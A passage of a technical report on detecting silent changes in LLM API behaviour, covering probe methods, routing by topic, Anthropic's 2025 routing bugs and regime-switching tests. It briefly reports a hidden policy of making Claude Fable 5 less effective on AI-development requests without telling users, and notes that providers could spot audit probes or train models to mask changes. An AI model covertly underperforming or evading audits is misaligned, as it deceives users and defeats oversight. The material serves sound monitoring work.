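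Averaging over prompts also reintroduces dilution. If an update affects only one of 25 prompts, averaging divides its effect by 25 but the noise only by five, so the effect is a fifth as large relative to the noise as it would be in a test of that prompt alone. Testing each prompt separately is better for detecting such a change, because a Bonferroni correction for 25 tests raises the threshold only from 1.96 to about 3.1 standard errors.

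### The letter "x" as a probe

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduce the probe to the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. They examine the log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest candidates for that token. Services that return log-probabilities list between 5 and 20 candidates, so one request yields several precise numbers instead of a single token.

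These numbers fluctuate even if the model stays the same. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly alter the arithmetic. The tester therefore sends "x" several times in each period, averages the log-probability of each candidate token, and computes

S = (1/k) Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|,

where ā_i and b̄_i are the averages for token i before and after, and k is the number of tokens observed. If two tokens averaged −0.50 and −1.20 before, for example, and −0.52 and −1.10 after, S would be (0.02 + 0.10)/2 = 0.06. A permutation test shows whether 0.06 is more than chance would produce. This works only if the fluctuations are similar in both periods. A tester who sampled at night before an update and at midday after it might detect nothing more than busier servers.

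To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of 58 altered versions of each of five open models. Some versions were trained further on between 1 and 512 conversations, and others had weights deleted or random noise added. The table gives the AUC, the probability that comparing the original with an altered model yields a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5. The cost is for one round of prompts every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's price.

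| Method | Prompts | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 1 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 100 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two methods largely overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so the main advantage of the letter "x" over the algebra questions is its lower price.

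Chauvin and colleagues also sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. For this they replaced the permutation test with a stricter rule, comparing each day's 24 responses with the next day's and flagging a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The rule should rarely mistake ordinary fluctuations for a change, but it probably misses many small changes. Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. Of the four providers whose reactions the paper reports, two did not answer the researchers' questions and two declined to share details. The method works only on endpoints that return log-probabilities, which were 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

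### Prompts where two answers nearly tie

B3IT, a later method from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the answer. It searches for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token.

The method depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing tokens. If one of two tokens leads the other by g in the model's raw scores, the model picks it with probability

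1/(1 + e^(−g/T)),

where T is the temperature. At T = 0.01, a tie gives each token a 50% chance. If a tiny change to the weights moves g from 0 to 0.01, the probability rises to 73%. If the lead was already 1, the model picks the first token practically every time, and a change of 0.01 makes no visible difference. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become ever easier to detect at a tie and ever harder to detect elsewhere. The result for ties requires that the change doesn't move all the tied scores by the same amount. They show that this holds for almost every direction in which the weights could move.

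Rounding and numerical noise make exact ties fairly common, though in theory they should almost never occur. B3IT finds them by sending random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those whose answers differ. It found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT achieved an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year, using five of these prompts with three answers to each. Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67.

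When two tokens are equally likely, three answers all agree by chance a quarter of the time, even if the model is unchanged. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more. They found eight such changes. One coincided with a public changelog entry from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

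### Fingerprints from a fixed set of prompts

Ties belong to one particular model, so a tester using B3IT may have to search for new ones after each change. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid this by using the same prompts for every model. Each "fingerprint" takes 800 short requests. They convert the answers into embeddings and compute, for each prompt,

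2 × (average distance between old and new answers) − (average distance among old answers) − (average distance among new answers).

This statistic has the same form as the one in Model Equality Testing, but uses distances instead of similarities. The method adds up the results for all prompts, runs a permutation test that shuffles answers within each prompt, and accumulates evidence from one fingerprint to the next, much as a betting monitor accumulates wealth.

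To validate the system, Leshin and colleagues ran a model on their own server and changed it in five ways, which included switching to a different model family, switching to a newer version and quantising the model. Four of the changes triggered an alarm at the next hourly fingerprint. The fifth, a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints to trigger one. On commercial services, one provider of the model Kimi K2 triggered an alarm at nearly every fingerprint in November 2025, while the endpoint run by the model's creator triggered none. A tester would struggle to pick out an update on an endpoint as unstable as that provider's.

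Summing over prompts dilutes a change that affects only one prompt. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this dilution in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*. They ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, 50 times for each of five prompts, and compare its preferences with stored ones. They calculate a p-value, p_j, for each prompt and average the transformed values tan(π(½ − p_j)). This turns a p-value of 0.5 into 0 and one of 0.0001 into about 3,200, so a single strong result dominates the average. If one prompt has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.0005.

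The test detected nearly all substitutions among 16 models, and each audit cost a few cents or less at the four reported prices. It also often rejected the correct model after some minor changes to settings, such as adding a neutral system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request). This is useful to an operator who wants to know about any change, but the operator can't tell the cause from the alarm alone. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar comparison to a model's choice of tools.

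### Why an unrelated prompt can reveal an update

It may seem odd that the letter "x" can reveal that a model has had extra training on conversations about something else. The reason is that all prompts pass through the same weights. If an update moves the weights by a small step ε in direction h, the log-probabilities for "x" move by roughly

ε·J·h,

where J describes how sensitive they are to each weight. This is zero only if the update happens to be perpendicular to everything that matters for "x", which is unlikely with billions of weights. Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on computer code was detectable with Wikipedia prompts. In the log-probability study, prompts ranging from one or two tokens to 33 differed by only about one percentage point in AUC.

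An update to the weights can therefore be detected with the prompt "x" even if users notice its effects on only one topic. The probe shows that the model has changed, but not which inputs are affected or whether the change matters. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using it as a cheap first alarm that triggers more thorough tests.

Many changes don't alter the weights, though. If a provider adds a rule that sends legal questions to another model, "x" still reaches the old one, and its log-probabilities don't change. The probe would also miss the idle-session bug in Claude Code, which dropped earlier reasoning, because a one-letter request has none. A fault in the software that handles prompts of more than 50,000 tokens wouldn't affect "x" either. Repeating the probe more often can't reveal these changes, because they have no effect on its output. Even a change to the weights can go undetected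 if a provider trains the model to keep its ordinary answers the same. The B3IT proof covers almost every direction of change in the weights, but such an update isn't in a random direction, so it could be one of the exceptions.

None of these studies tested a change that affects only some prompts. Chauvin and colleagues mention that providers might "serve different variants based on query characteristics", but TinyChange contains no such variant. Leshin and colleagues changed the whole endpoint each time. Miao and colleagues give a formula in which the chance of reaching a substitute model depends on the prompt, but in their simulations that chance is the same for every request. The fine-tuning experiment of Gao and colleagues comes closest, since the training data covered one domain and the test prompts another. The published detection rates therefore don't measure how well these probes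 find drift that affects only some prompts.

### How many prompts cover a small region

To detect a change that exists only in a region R, at least one probe has to lie in R. If a tester draws k prompts at random from ordinary traffic, the probability that they all miss a region with share p is

(1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.008, the probability that all 25 prompts miss the region is 0.992^25 ≈ 0.82. To have at least one prompt in the region with 95% probability, the tester needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.992) ≈ 373 prompts, or roughly 3/p.

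The tester must then repeat each prompt often enough to notice a change. With a Bonferroni correction for 373 prompts, the threshold is about 3.8 standard errors, and 80% power to detect a shift of one standard deviation requires 44 answers per prompt in each period, or about 16,000 requests in total per period. On average, three prompts lie in the region, so the chance of detecting at least one shift is about 91%. Searching 1,000 candidate groups in ordinary traffic needed only about 6,000 requests, but random probes don't require a list of groups. Repeated answers to one prompt also tend to vary less than answers to different prompts, so a shift of the same absolute size is easier to detect.

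A *stratified* prompt set takes a fixed number of prompts from each of several groups, such as languages or length bands. Stratifying doesn't always help. Suppose traffic divides into 25 equal groups and an update affects a fifth of one of them, which again makes p = 0.008. Fourteen prompts from that group have a 95% chance of including an affected one. But the tester doesn't know which group it is, so they need 14 from each, or 350 in total, which is hardly fewer than the 373 needed with random drawing. Stratifying does help with rare groups. If requests in some language make up 0.03% of traffic and an update affects all of them, one prompt in that language is enough, while random drawing would take about 10,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including one.

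A tester can also choose prompts on either side of a suspected boundary, for instance by padding the same text to 49,000 and 51,000 tokens. This makes the same comparison as a jump test, but at two chosen lengths and without a bandwidth. But at the input price of $3 per million tokens that Chauvin and colleagues use, sending one 75,000-token request every hour costs about $2,000 a year, compared with $0.14 for the prompt "x". The cheapest methods therefore use mostly short prompts, far from the lengths at which a fault in handling long prompts would appear.

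Prompts from real traffic would also make it harder for a provider to hide a change. Chauvin and colleagues and Miao and colleagues both point out that a provider could recognise the probes and keep answering them with the old model. Several hundred varied requests would be harder to pick out than a lone "x" that arrives every hour, which a service could easily spot.

### Replaying logged requests through both versions

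An operator who still has the old version can send logged requests through both it and the new one. In this *paired replay*, each request serves as its own control, so differences between requests cancel out and only the randomness in each answer remains. If three quarters of the variance in a score comes from differences between requests, the operator needs a quarter as many requests as in a comparison of two separate samples.

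In the refusal example, the pooled comparison needed about 42,000 requests per window. With replay, only requests that one version refuses and the other answers are informative. If chance makes 1% of requests switch from an answer to a refusal and 1% switch the other way, and the update makes a further 0.4% switch from an answer to a refusal, about 12,000 logged requests give 80% power. If both versions always responded identically except where the update had an effect, about 2,000 would be enough, because six switches in the same direction give a p-value of 3.1%.

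An operator can get closer to the lower figure by controlling the randomness a language model uses to pick its tokens. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests that compare distributions of answers from checks that use the same random seed as a trusted reference. With the same seed, an unchanged model should repeat most of its answer, apart from small numerical differences.

Replay also makes it easier to find a region where behaviour changed. Both versions receive the same mix of inputs, as in a random rollout, but with replay the operator can also compute the difference between versions for every request and apply subgroup-finding methods to those differences. A sample of 12,000 requests contains about 96 from a region with p = 0.008, so coverage is rarely a problem.

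But the replay has to go through the whole system. If Anthropic had replayed only the final prompts of Claude Code sessions directly to the model, it would have bypassed the code that deleted the earlier reasoning. To reproduce the bug, it would have had to replay entire sessions, including the pauses. Agents that edit files or send messages need a sandbox, or the replay will repeat those actions. In a conversation, the user's later messages respond to the old version's answers, so they may make little sense after the new version's. Some faults depend on which server handles a request, so a replay on other machines may not show them. Outsiders usually can't run the old version, but they can save its answers to a set of prompts before the change.

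### Services that route requests by topic

Several providers have deliberately changed how their services respond to particular topics, so regional drift is a practical concern. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a router that could switch models mid-chat when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch applied to one message at a time. According to The Decoder, users could find out about a switch only by asking the model.

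On 3 October, OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that this reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. The two changes targeted similar conversations, but an update to the model's weights would probably shift the log-probabilities for "x", if a tester could get them, while the router would not change them.

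In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. On average, they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. For requests about developing frontier language models, however, the original system card, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, said that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that no other model would take over. Anthropic would instead make Fable 5 less effective at such work, for example by modifying the prompt. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes this as a silent switch to a less capable model, which doesn't match the card's wording.

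Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Twenty-five prompts drawn at random from all traffic would miss the affected traffic 99.3% of the time. An affected organisation that drew prompts from its own requests would have had a much better chance of including an affected one. But the safeguards were in place from launch, so comparing Fable 5 with its own earlier answers would have shown no change. A tester would have needed to compare it with an unrestricted version.

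Anthropic reversed the policy within days, and flagged requests now visibly fall back to another model. According to a statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic had hidden the safeguards because "visible safeguards can be probed" and making them robust enough takes time. Repeated prompts that let a customer detect a restriction can also help an attacker find its boundaries.

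A clearer example of a change over time came on 7 August 2026. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and Anthropic then retrained the classifier that decides which ones to pass on. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. This is regional drift with a known date and topic. A tester who had been sending everyday questions about lab results or symptoms would probably have seen many of the answers start to come from Fable 5 instead of the fallback model, while one who sent only "x" would have had no reason to see any difference.

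If a test prompt is among the affected inputs, a switch to another model is usually easy to detect. Gao and colleagues detected every substitution they tried between models from different families, but only about three quarters of those between some pairs of Llama models. Some services announce the switch. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, reports that when OpenAI's coding tool flags a request as a cybersecurity risk, it reroutes the request to GPT-5.2 and shows the user a notice. A tester can detect these switches by recording the notices.

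Choosing a realistic probe is harder. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, so a document attached to a harmless question can trigger a switch. The apps switch models automatically by default, but API customers have to set this up themselves, so probes sent through the API may get a refusal where an app user would get another model's answer. Anthropic also says it is refining the safeguards by considering how much it trusts an account, so two people could send the same prompt and get answers from different models.

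## When the variable that decides the change is not recorded

If a service chooses a model partly by how much it trusts the user, an analyst who has only the prompts lacks the variable that separates the affected requests from the rest. The server that handles a request can also be a hidden variable, as it was when the quality of Anthropic's Claude models fell for some users in August and September 2025.

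### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs. On 5 August, one of them began sending some short-context requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were configured for a forthcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. At first the bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

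The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too, so some users were affected much more than others. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The misrouted share of requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on 18 September.

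Meanwhile, on 25 August, Anthropic had deployed a faulty configuration to some of its servers with Google's TPU chips. As a result, the models occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. This affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

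The remaining bug was in the step that picks the next token. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the bug. Anthropic removed the workaround in late August because it believed it had fixed the underlying cause. The bug then appeared in Haiku 3.5, and probably in some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests. It depended on unrelated factors like which operations ran just before and whether a debugging tool was on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

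### Why evaluations and complaints did not isolate them

Before a release, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks by engineers, and deployed first to a small "canary" group. None of these checks caught the problem. Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy and missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake.

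Dilution can't be the whole explanation. If a misrouted answer scored one standard deviation worse than a normal one, a comparison of two windows would have needed about 245,000 requests in each when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, but only about 600 when 16% were. An evaluation with a few hundred questions would have had a fair chance of detecting the drop at 16% if its questions went through the faulty routing and its score reflected the damage. Anthropic's remedies address both conditions. It developed evaluations that distinguish working systems from broken ones more reliably, and decided to run them continuously on production systems.

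Complaints were also hard to interpret. At first they looked like normal variation in performance (InfoQ, 2025). Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates, and many users saw nothing wrong. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the failures they were trying to reproduce. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the load-balancing change, because it had no clear way to link reports to recent changes.

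Anthropic diagnosed the problem in stages. On 9 September, its public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs as resolved while the company was still investigating reports about Opus 4.1. Three days later, the report added Opus 3 to the models affected by one of the bugs.

### What each test sees

Let H be 1 for a request that reaches a faulty server and 0 otherwise, and let a(x) be the probability that H = 1 when the visible state is x. If the fault shifts scores by δ, the averaging formula for summaries gives a visible shift of

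a(x)·δ.

Suppose first that a(x) is 0.008 for every prompt. The expected residual is then the same everywhere, so there are no real differences between subgroups to find. Splitting the traffic by any property of the prompt is as unhelpful as splitting the Polish legal questions by length. The marked CUSUM gets its largest sum by including every state, which makes it an ordinary CUSUM of residuals. Conditioning still protects against changes in the mix of prompts, but it doesn't help find the fault.

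If a(x) rises smoothly, some of the advantage returns, though not for a jump test. Suppose the chance of misrouting grew steadily from zero for the shortest prompts to 16% at 100,000 tokens. Each request would still go to either the right server or the wrong one, but the visible shift would rise gradually, by 0.016δ for every 10,000 tokens, and the jump test's negative weights would remove it. Comparing long prompts before and after the change would work better.

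The scores still jump only if a(x), the share of inputs at x that are affected, jumps. If only prompts over 50,000 tokens can go to the wrong server, and a fifth of them do, the scores jump by 0.2δ at 50,000 tokens. A test then needs about 25 times as much data as it would to detect a jump of δ.

Separating traffic by a related variable, such as platform, can help considerably. Assuming the same one-standard-deviation shift, a pooled test on Amazon's service would have needed almost five million requests per window even at the peak, and one on Google's nearly a trillion. An analyst who looked at Anthropic's own platform separately would have avoided diluting the fault with that nearly unaffected traffic.

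When the state is hidden, it is also harder to distinguish a change in the model from a change in the input mix. On 29 August, quality fell because more requests reached the misconfigured servers; neither the model nor those servers had to change. This is a change in the input mix if the logs record server type, but otherwise it appears as a change in the average score at every visible state. No test that conditions only on prompts can distinguish that from a model update.

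Repeated test prompts have a related weakness if routing ties each session to one server, because a tester who sends the letter "x" 100 times in one session learns about only that server. The tester would therefore need 373 separate sessions, with one probe in each, to have a 95% chance of reaching a region with 0.8% of traffic. The tester could also assign a change to the wrong date. If one day's session reaches a good server and the next day's reaches a bad one, the results will differ between the two days even though the fault may be weeks old.

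### A state recorded with error

Sometimes the deciding variable is logged inaccurately. An operator might estimate a prompt's length from its character count, while the software that treats long prompts differently counts tokens. Economists have studied this problem in *regression discontinuity* designs, which estimate the effect of a rule by comparing cases on either side of a cut-off, such as an income limit for a benefit. They call the state variable the running variable.

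*Estimating the Variance of Measurement Errors in Running Variables* (2017) distinguishes measurement errors in the running variable from a "fuzzy" cut-off, where the probability of treatment still jumps, as in the example where a fifth of long prompts go astray. These errors smooth the jump away.

Suppose an update raises refusals by 10 percentage points above 50,000 tokens, and recorded lengths have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens. If prompts are spread evenly over nearby lengths, the measured rise is 1.6 points at a recorded length of 48,000 tokens, 5 points at 50,000 and 8.4 points at 52,000. A jump test with a bandwidth of 10,000 tokens may still react to this rise, but one with a bandwidth of 1,000 tokens treats it as a slope and removes most of it. Comparing whole bands is much less sensitive to the error. The average rise between 50,000 and 100,000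 tokens falls only from 10 points to about 9.7, even if the change also ends abruptly at 100,000.

In an example from *The Devil is in the Tails* (2016), the true state is a whole number from −10 to 10, and the average outcome jumps by 0.48 at zero. The recorded state differs from the true state by a whole number from −3 to 3, each equally likely. Near zero, each recorded value can come from any of seven true values, so the single jump becomes seven steps of about 0.07 when the average outcome is plotted against the recorded state.

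According to Dong and Kolesár (2021), in *When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?*, an analyst can ignore measurement error if the recorded value still puts every case on the correct side of the cut-off, and if the average outcome would otherwise vary smoothly with the recorded value. The estimate then describes cases whose recorded value equals the cut-off. For a cut-off at 50,000 tokens, rounding prompt lengths down to the nearest thousand meets the first condition, but rounding them to the nearest thousand does not, because a prompt of 49,700 tokens is then recorded as 50,000. The analyst can fix this by dropping all prompts recorded as exactly 50,000, called "doughnut" trimming, and extending the trend on each side across the gap. This fix requires knowing roughly where the cut-off is, which is often what the analyst is trying to find out.

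### Inferring an unseen regime from the scores

When the logs contain no trace of the deciding variable, the scores themselves may still carry some information. A *Markov-switching model* assumes that a series moves between regimes that nobody observes. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour (2024), in *MSTest*, trace the idea to Goldfeld and Quandt in 1973 and its popularity to James Hamilton, who applied it to US economic growth in 1989. In its simplest form,

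Y_t = μ_0 + noise, in the normal regime;

Y_t = μ_1 + noise, in the faulty regime.

The normal regime continues to the next observation with probability g, and the faulty one with probability b. In the long run, the series spends a share

w = (1 − g)/(2 − g − b)

of its time in the faulty regime. In the threshold models that the jump test grew out of, an observed variable selects the regime. Here the analyst has to work out the regime's probability from the scores.

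Suppose scores average 0 in the normal regime and −1 in the faulty one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and let g = 0.99 and b = 0.9. Before seeing any scores, the analyst gives the faulty regime a probability of 9%. A score of −1.5 is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely under the faulty regime, which raises the probability to 21%. Since regimes tend to last, most of this probability carries over to the next observation, so a second score of −1.5 raises it to 40% and a third to 62%. If the regime were drawn afresh each time, each of these scores would only raise the probability from 9% to 21%. Sticky routing therefore makes a fault easier to infer, although it is worse for the people affected.

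### Why it is hard to test for regimes

The calculation assumes that two regimes exist. An analyst can test this assumption by using the log-likelihood ratio to compare how well a one-regime model and a two-regime model fit the data. The usual tables of thresholds do not apply to this test.

If there is only one regime, the probabilities g and b have no meaning. Hansen's threshold test had the same problem with its cut-off r. An additional difficulty, according to Carrasco and Hu (2004), in *Optimal test for Markov switching*, makes this test harder than tests for thresholds or for breaks in time. A small gap between regimes, δ = μ_1 − μ_0, hardly changes the fit at first, because the one-regime model absorbs the shift in the mean. What remains is mostly a correlation between nearby scores. For scores j steps apart, the hidden regime adds

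w(1 − w)·δ²·(g + b − 1)^j

to their covariance. The signal is proportional to δ², so halving the gap leaves a quarter of the signal and takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times as much in an ordinary comparison of two means. Carrasco and Hu put this as a detectable gap that shrinks like n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2).

If the regimes are independent from one observation to the next, g + b = 1 and even the correlation disappears, so the analyst must rely on the shape of the distribution. *Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2018) shows that with normally distributed noise, the smallest detectable gap in some cases shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/8), so detecting a gap half as large takes 256 times as much data.

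Hansen proposed the first solution in 1992. As Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour explain, the analyst computes a standardised likelihood ratio for every combination of candidate values for g, b, and the faulty regime's mean and standard deviation, then takes the largest ratio. Hansen did not find the exact distribution of this maximum, but found another quantity that is at least as large when there is only one regime. A threshold based on that quantity keeps false alarms at or below the target, but it may be higher than necessary and reduce the test's power. The search is also slow, since 20 candidate values for each of the four parameters would give 160,000 combinations.

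Cho and White (2007), in *Testing for Regime Switching*, simplify the problem by ignoring the order of the scores. They test whether the scores look like a mixture of two distributions, and handle the case where one regime has a share of exactly zero. The test in Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger (2014), *Optimal Test for Markov Switching Parameters*, by contrast, relies on serial correlation. It requires fitting only the one-regime model and also covers hidden parameters that vary in other ways.

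Qu and Zhuo (2021), in *Likelihood Ratio-Based Tests for Markov Regime Switching*, use both kinds of evidence. They work out how the likelihood ratio itself behaves in large samples, add corrections for smaller ones, and find the threshold by simulation. Their simulations compare the three tests on series of 500 observations in which each value also depends on the previous one. The table shows how often each test rejected the hypothesis of a single regime at the 5% level, with gaps measured in standard deviations of the noise.

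| Chance of staying in each regime | Gap | Qu and Zhuo | Cho and White | Carrasco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second regime | 0 | 7.0% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| 0.5 (independent) | 1.2 | 10.5% | 11.3% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 18.4% | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 59.3% | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| 0.5 (independent) | 2.0 | 76.1% | 85.1% | 5.7% |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 100% | 7.3% | 4.8% |

When regimes are independent, the tests can barely detect even a gap of 1.2 standard deviations. Persistence greatly increases the power of Qu and Zhuo's test but does not help Cho and White's. Carrasco and colleagues' test does poorly partly because, in this setting, the one-regime model can account for the persistence through the effect of the previous value. Qu and Zhuo calculate that in a simpler setting without that effect, the test has about the same power as their own when regimes are persistent (54% against 53%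 for a gap of 0.63). The simpler setting is closer to a deployed model answering unrelated requests.

The choice of test can also change the conclusion with real data. Qu and Zhuo's test found evidence of two regimes in 102 of 140 samples of US economic growth data ending at various dates between 1980 and 2014. The other two tests found it only once the samples included the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

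A common shortcut for simulating the threshold is to keep the explanatory variables fixed and generate only new outcomes. This works for tests of a break in time, but Qu and Zhuo found that for regime switching it could double the false-alarm rate, from 5% to 10%. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour instead simulate complete artificial series from the one-regime model. In the strictest version, they repeat this for all plausible parameter values and keep the largest p-value, which controls false alarms at any sample size but takes a lot of computation.

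### What a regime test can establish about drift

Rejecting a single regime shows that the scores are more varied or more strongly correlated than one regime would produce, but not that anything changed on a particular date. A service could have had two regimes since launch because users alternate between easy and hard tasks, or because two types of server have always behaved differently. An analyst looking for drift would therefore check whether describing the recent data requires a regime that the baseline did not. Kasahara and Shimotsu's test helps here because it can compare, say, two regimes with three.

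The model also fits permanent changes badly. If an update is never reversed, the new regime never ends and b equals 1. Qu and Zhuo exclude values of b that close to 1. Under their recommended setting, a regime can last at most 50 observations on average, while the routing fault lasted a month. An ordinary change-point test is better suited to a single lasting shift.

In a log sorted by arrival time, neighbouring requests usually come from different users, so they are almost independent even with sticky routing. Qu and Zhuo's test has the least power in this case. To benefit from sticky routing, the analyst has to group requests by user or session and keep each group in order. The published theory covers one long series, so applying it to thousands of short sessions would need new thresholds.

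For refusals, independent regimes are impossible to detect. If 90% of requests go to a server that refuses 2% of the time and the rest go to one that refuses 12% of the time, the overall refusal rate is 3%, and the log looks exactly like that of a single server with that rate. Other scores only partly avoid this problem, because the mixture test has to assume a shape for the noise. Answer lengths with a long tail, for example, could look like two regimes when there is only one.

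The simulations also provide little evidence about rare faults, because each regime in Qu and Zhuo's main experiments covers at least a quarter of the observations. When a regime's share w is only 0.8%, the factor w(1 − w) is about 0.008, compared with 0.25 when the two regimes are equally common.

### Grouping requests by user or session

Sticky routing also allows a much simpler test. The analyst can compare each user's mean score with the normal mean, without knowing anything about the servers. Suppose every request from an affected user goes to a faulty server, which lowers scores by one standard deviation. The mean of 20 scores has a standard error of 1/√20 ≈ 0.22 standard deviations, so an affected user's mean lies about 4.5 standard errors below normal.

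With 10,000 such users, the Bonferroni-corrected threshold is about 4.6 standard errors. If 0.8% of them (80 users) are affected, the test identifies about 37. An 80% chance of finding at least one affected user requires only about 260 users, or 5,200 requests, compared with 245,000 per window for the pooled test. This report's calculation assumes a precisely known baseline and users who are otherwise alike.

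The distance between an affected user's mean and the normal mean depends heavily on how consistently the router sends that user to the same version of the model. The table gives this distance in standard errors.

| Share of the user's requests affected | 20 requests | 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 5 |
| 16% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.8% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

When the server is chosen at random for each request, every user has the same small share of bad answers, so grouping by user does not help. Judging by Anthropic's figures, the 2025 fault was probably between this case and one where each user always gets the same server. If each user had stayed on one server and misrouting had been equally common everywhere, the fault would have reached about 16% of users, the share of requests affected at its peak. It reached about 30% of Claude Code users, so many of them probably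 had both good and bad sessions. In that case, grouping by session, or by user and day, would work better than averaging a user's whole month.

Users' normal means also differ. If they vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the affected user in the example is only 2.7 standard deviations from the average user. Comparing each user with their own past avoids the effect of these differences. With 20 earlier requests, the distance is 3.2 standard errors, and with 100 it is 4.1. This works only for users who have a history and still do much the same kind of work, because a programmer who starts a harder project may look like a user on a faulty server.

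This kind of monitor needs scores and an anonymous identifier, not the text of conversations, so it could have run within privacy controls like Anthropic's if a program could compute the scores. Once it has identified some affected sessions, engineers can look for what those sessions have in common.

### Recording the deciding variable

Analysts can find the common factor only if someone has logged it. If the monitoring data had included the server type, an analyst could have compared short requests on the long-context servers with short requests elsewhere on the same day. With plenty of normal requests for comparison, about eight misrouted requests from different sessions would be enough to detect a shift of one standard deviation with 80% power. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, about 1,000 requests of ordinary traffic would include that many. The comparison needs no earlier baseline,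 so it would also find a fault that had existed since launch. It has to exclude long prompts, which go to those servers by design and may be harder to answer.

An operator can't know in advance which variable will matter, but recording many of them costs little power. A search over 200 logged values, such as individual servers, software builds and settings, raises the number of misrouted requests needed from eight to about 20. Candidates include:

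- the server, its hardware and the software build that handled the request
- experiments and settings active at the time
- an identifier for the session, and the time since its last message
- any decision to pass the request to a different model

Recording session data would have exposed the idle-session bug in Claude Code, and recording the build would have helped with all three of that tool's faults in 2026. A dated record of deployments is just as valuable. If that record had included the load-balancing change, an analyst could have tested for a shift on 29 August without searching over dates.

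The token-selection bug depended on batch size, which a server can record, but also on neighbouring operations and on whether a debugging tool was running. No practical log captures every such condition, and more detailed logging might itself have changed the result. The bug also affected some requests but not other identical ones, so replaying a failed prompt might not have reproduced it.

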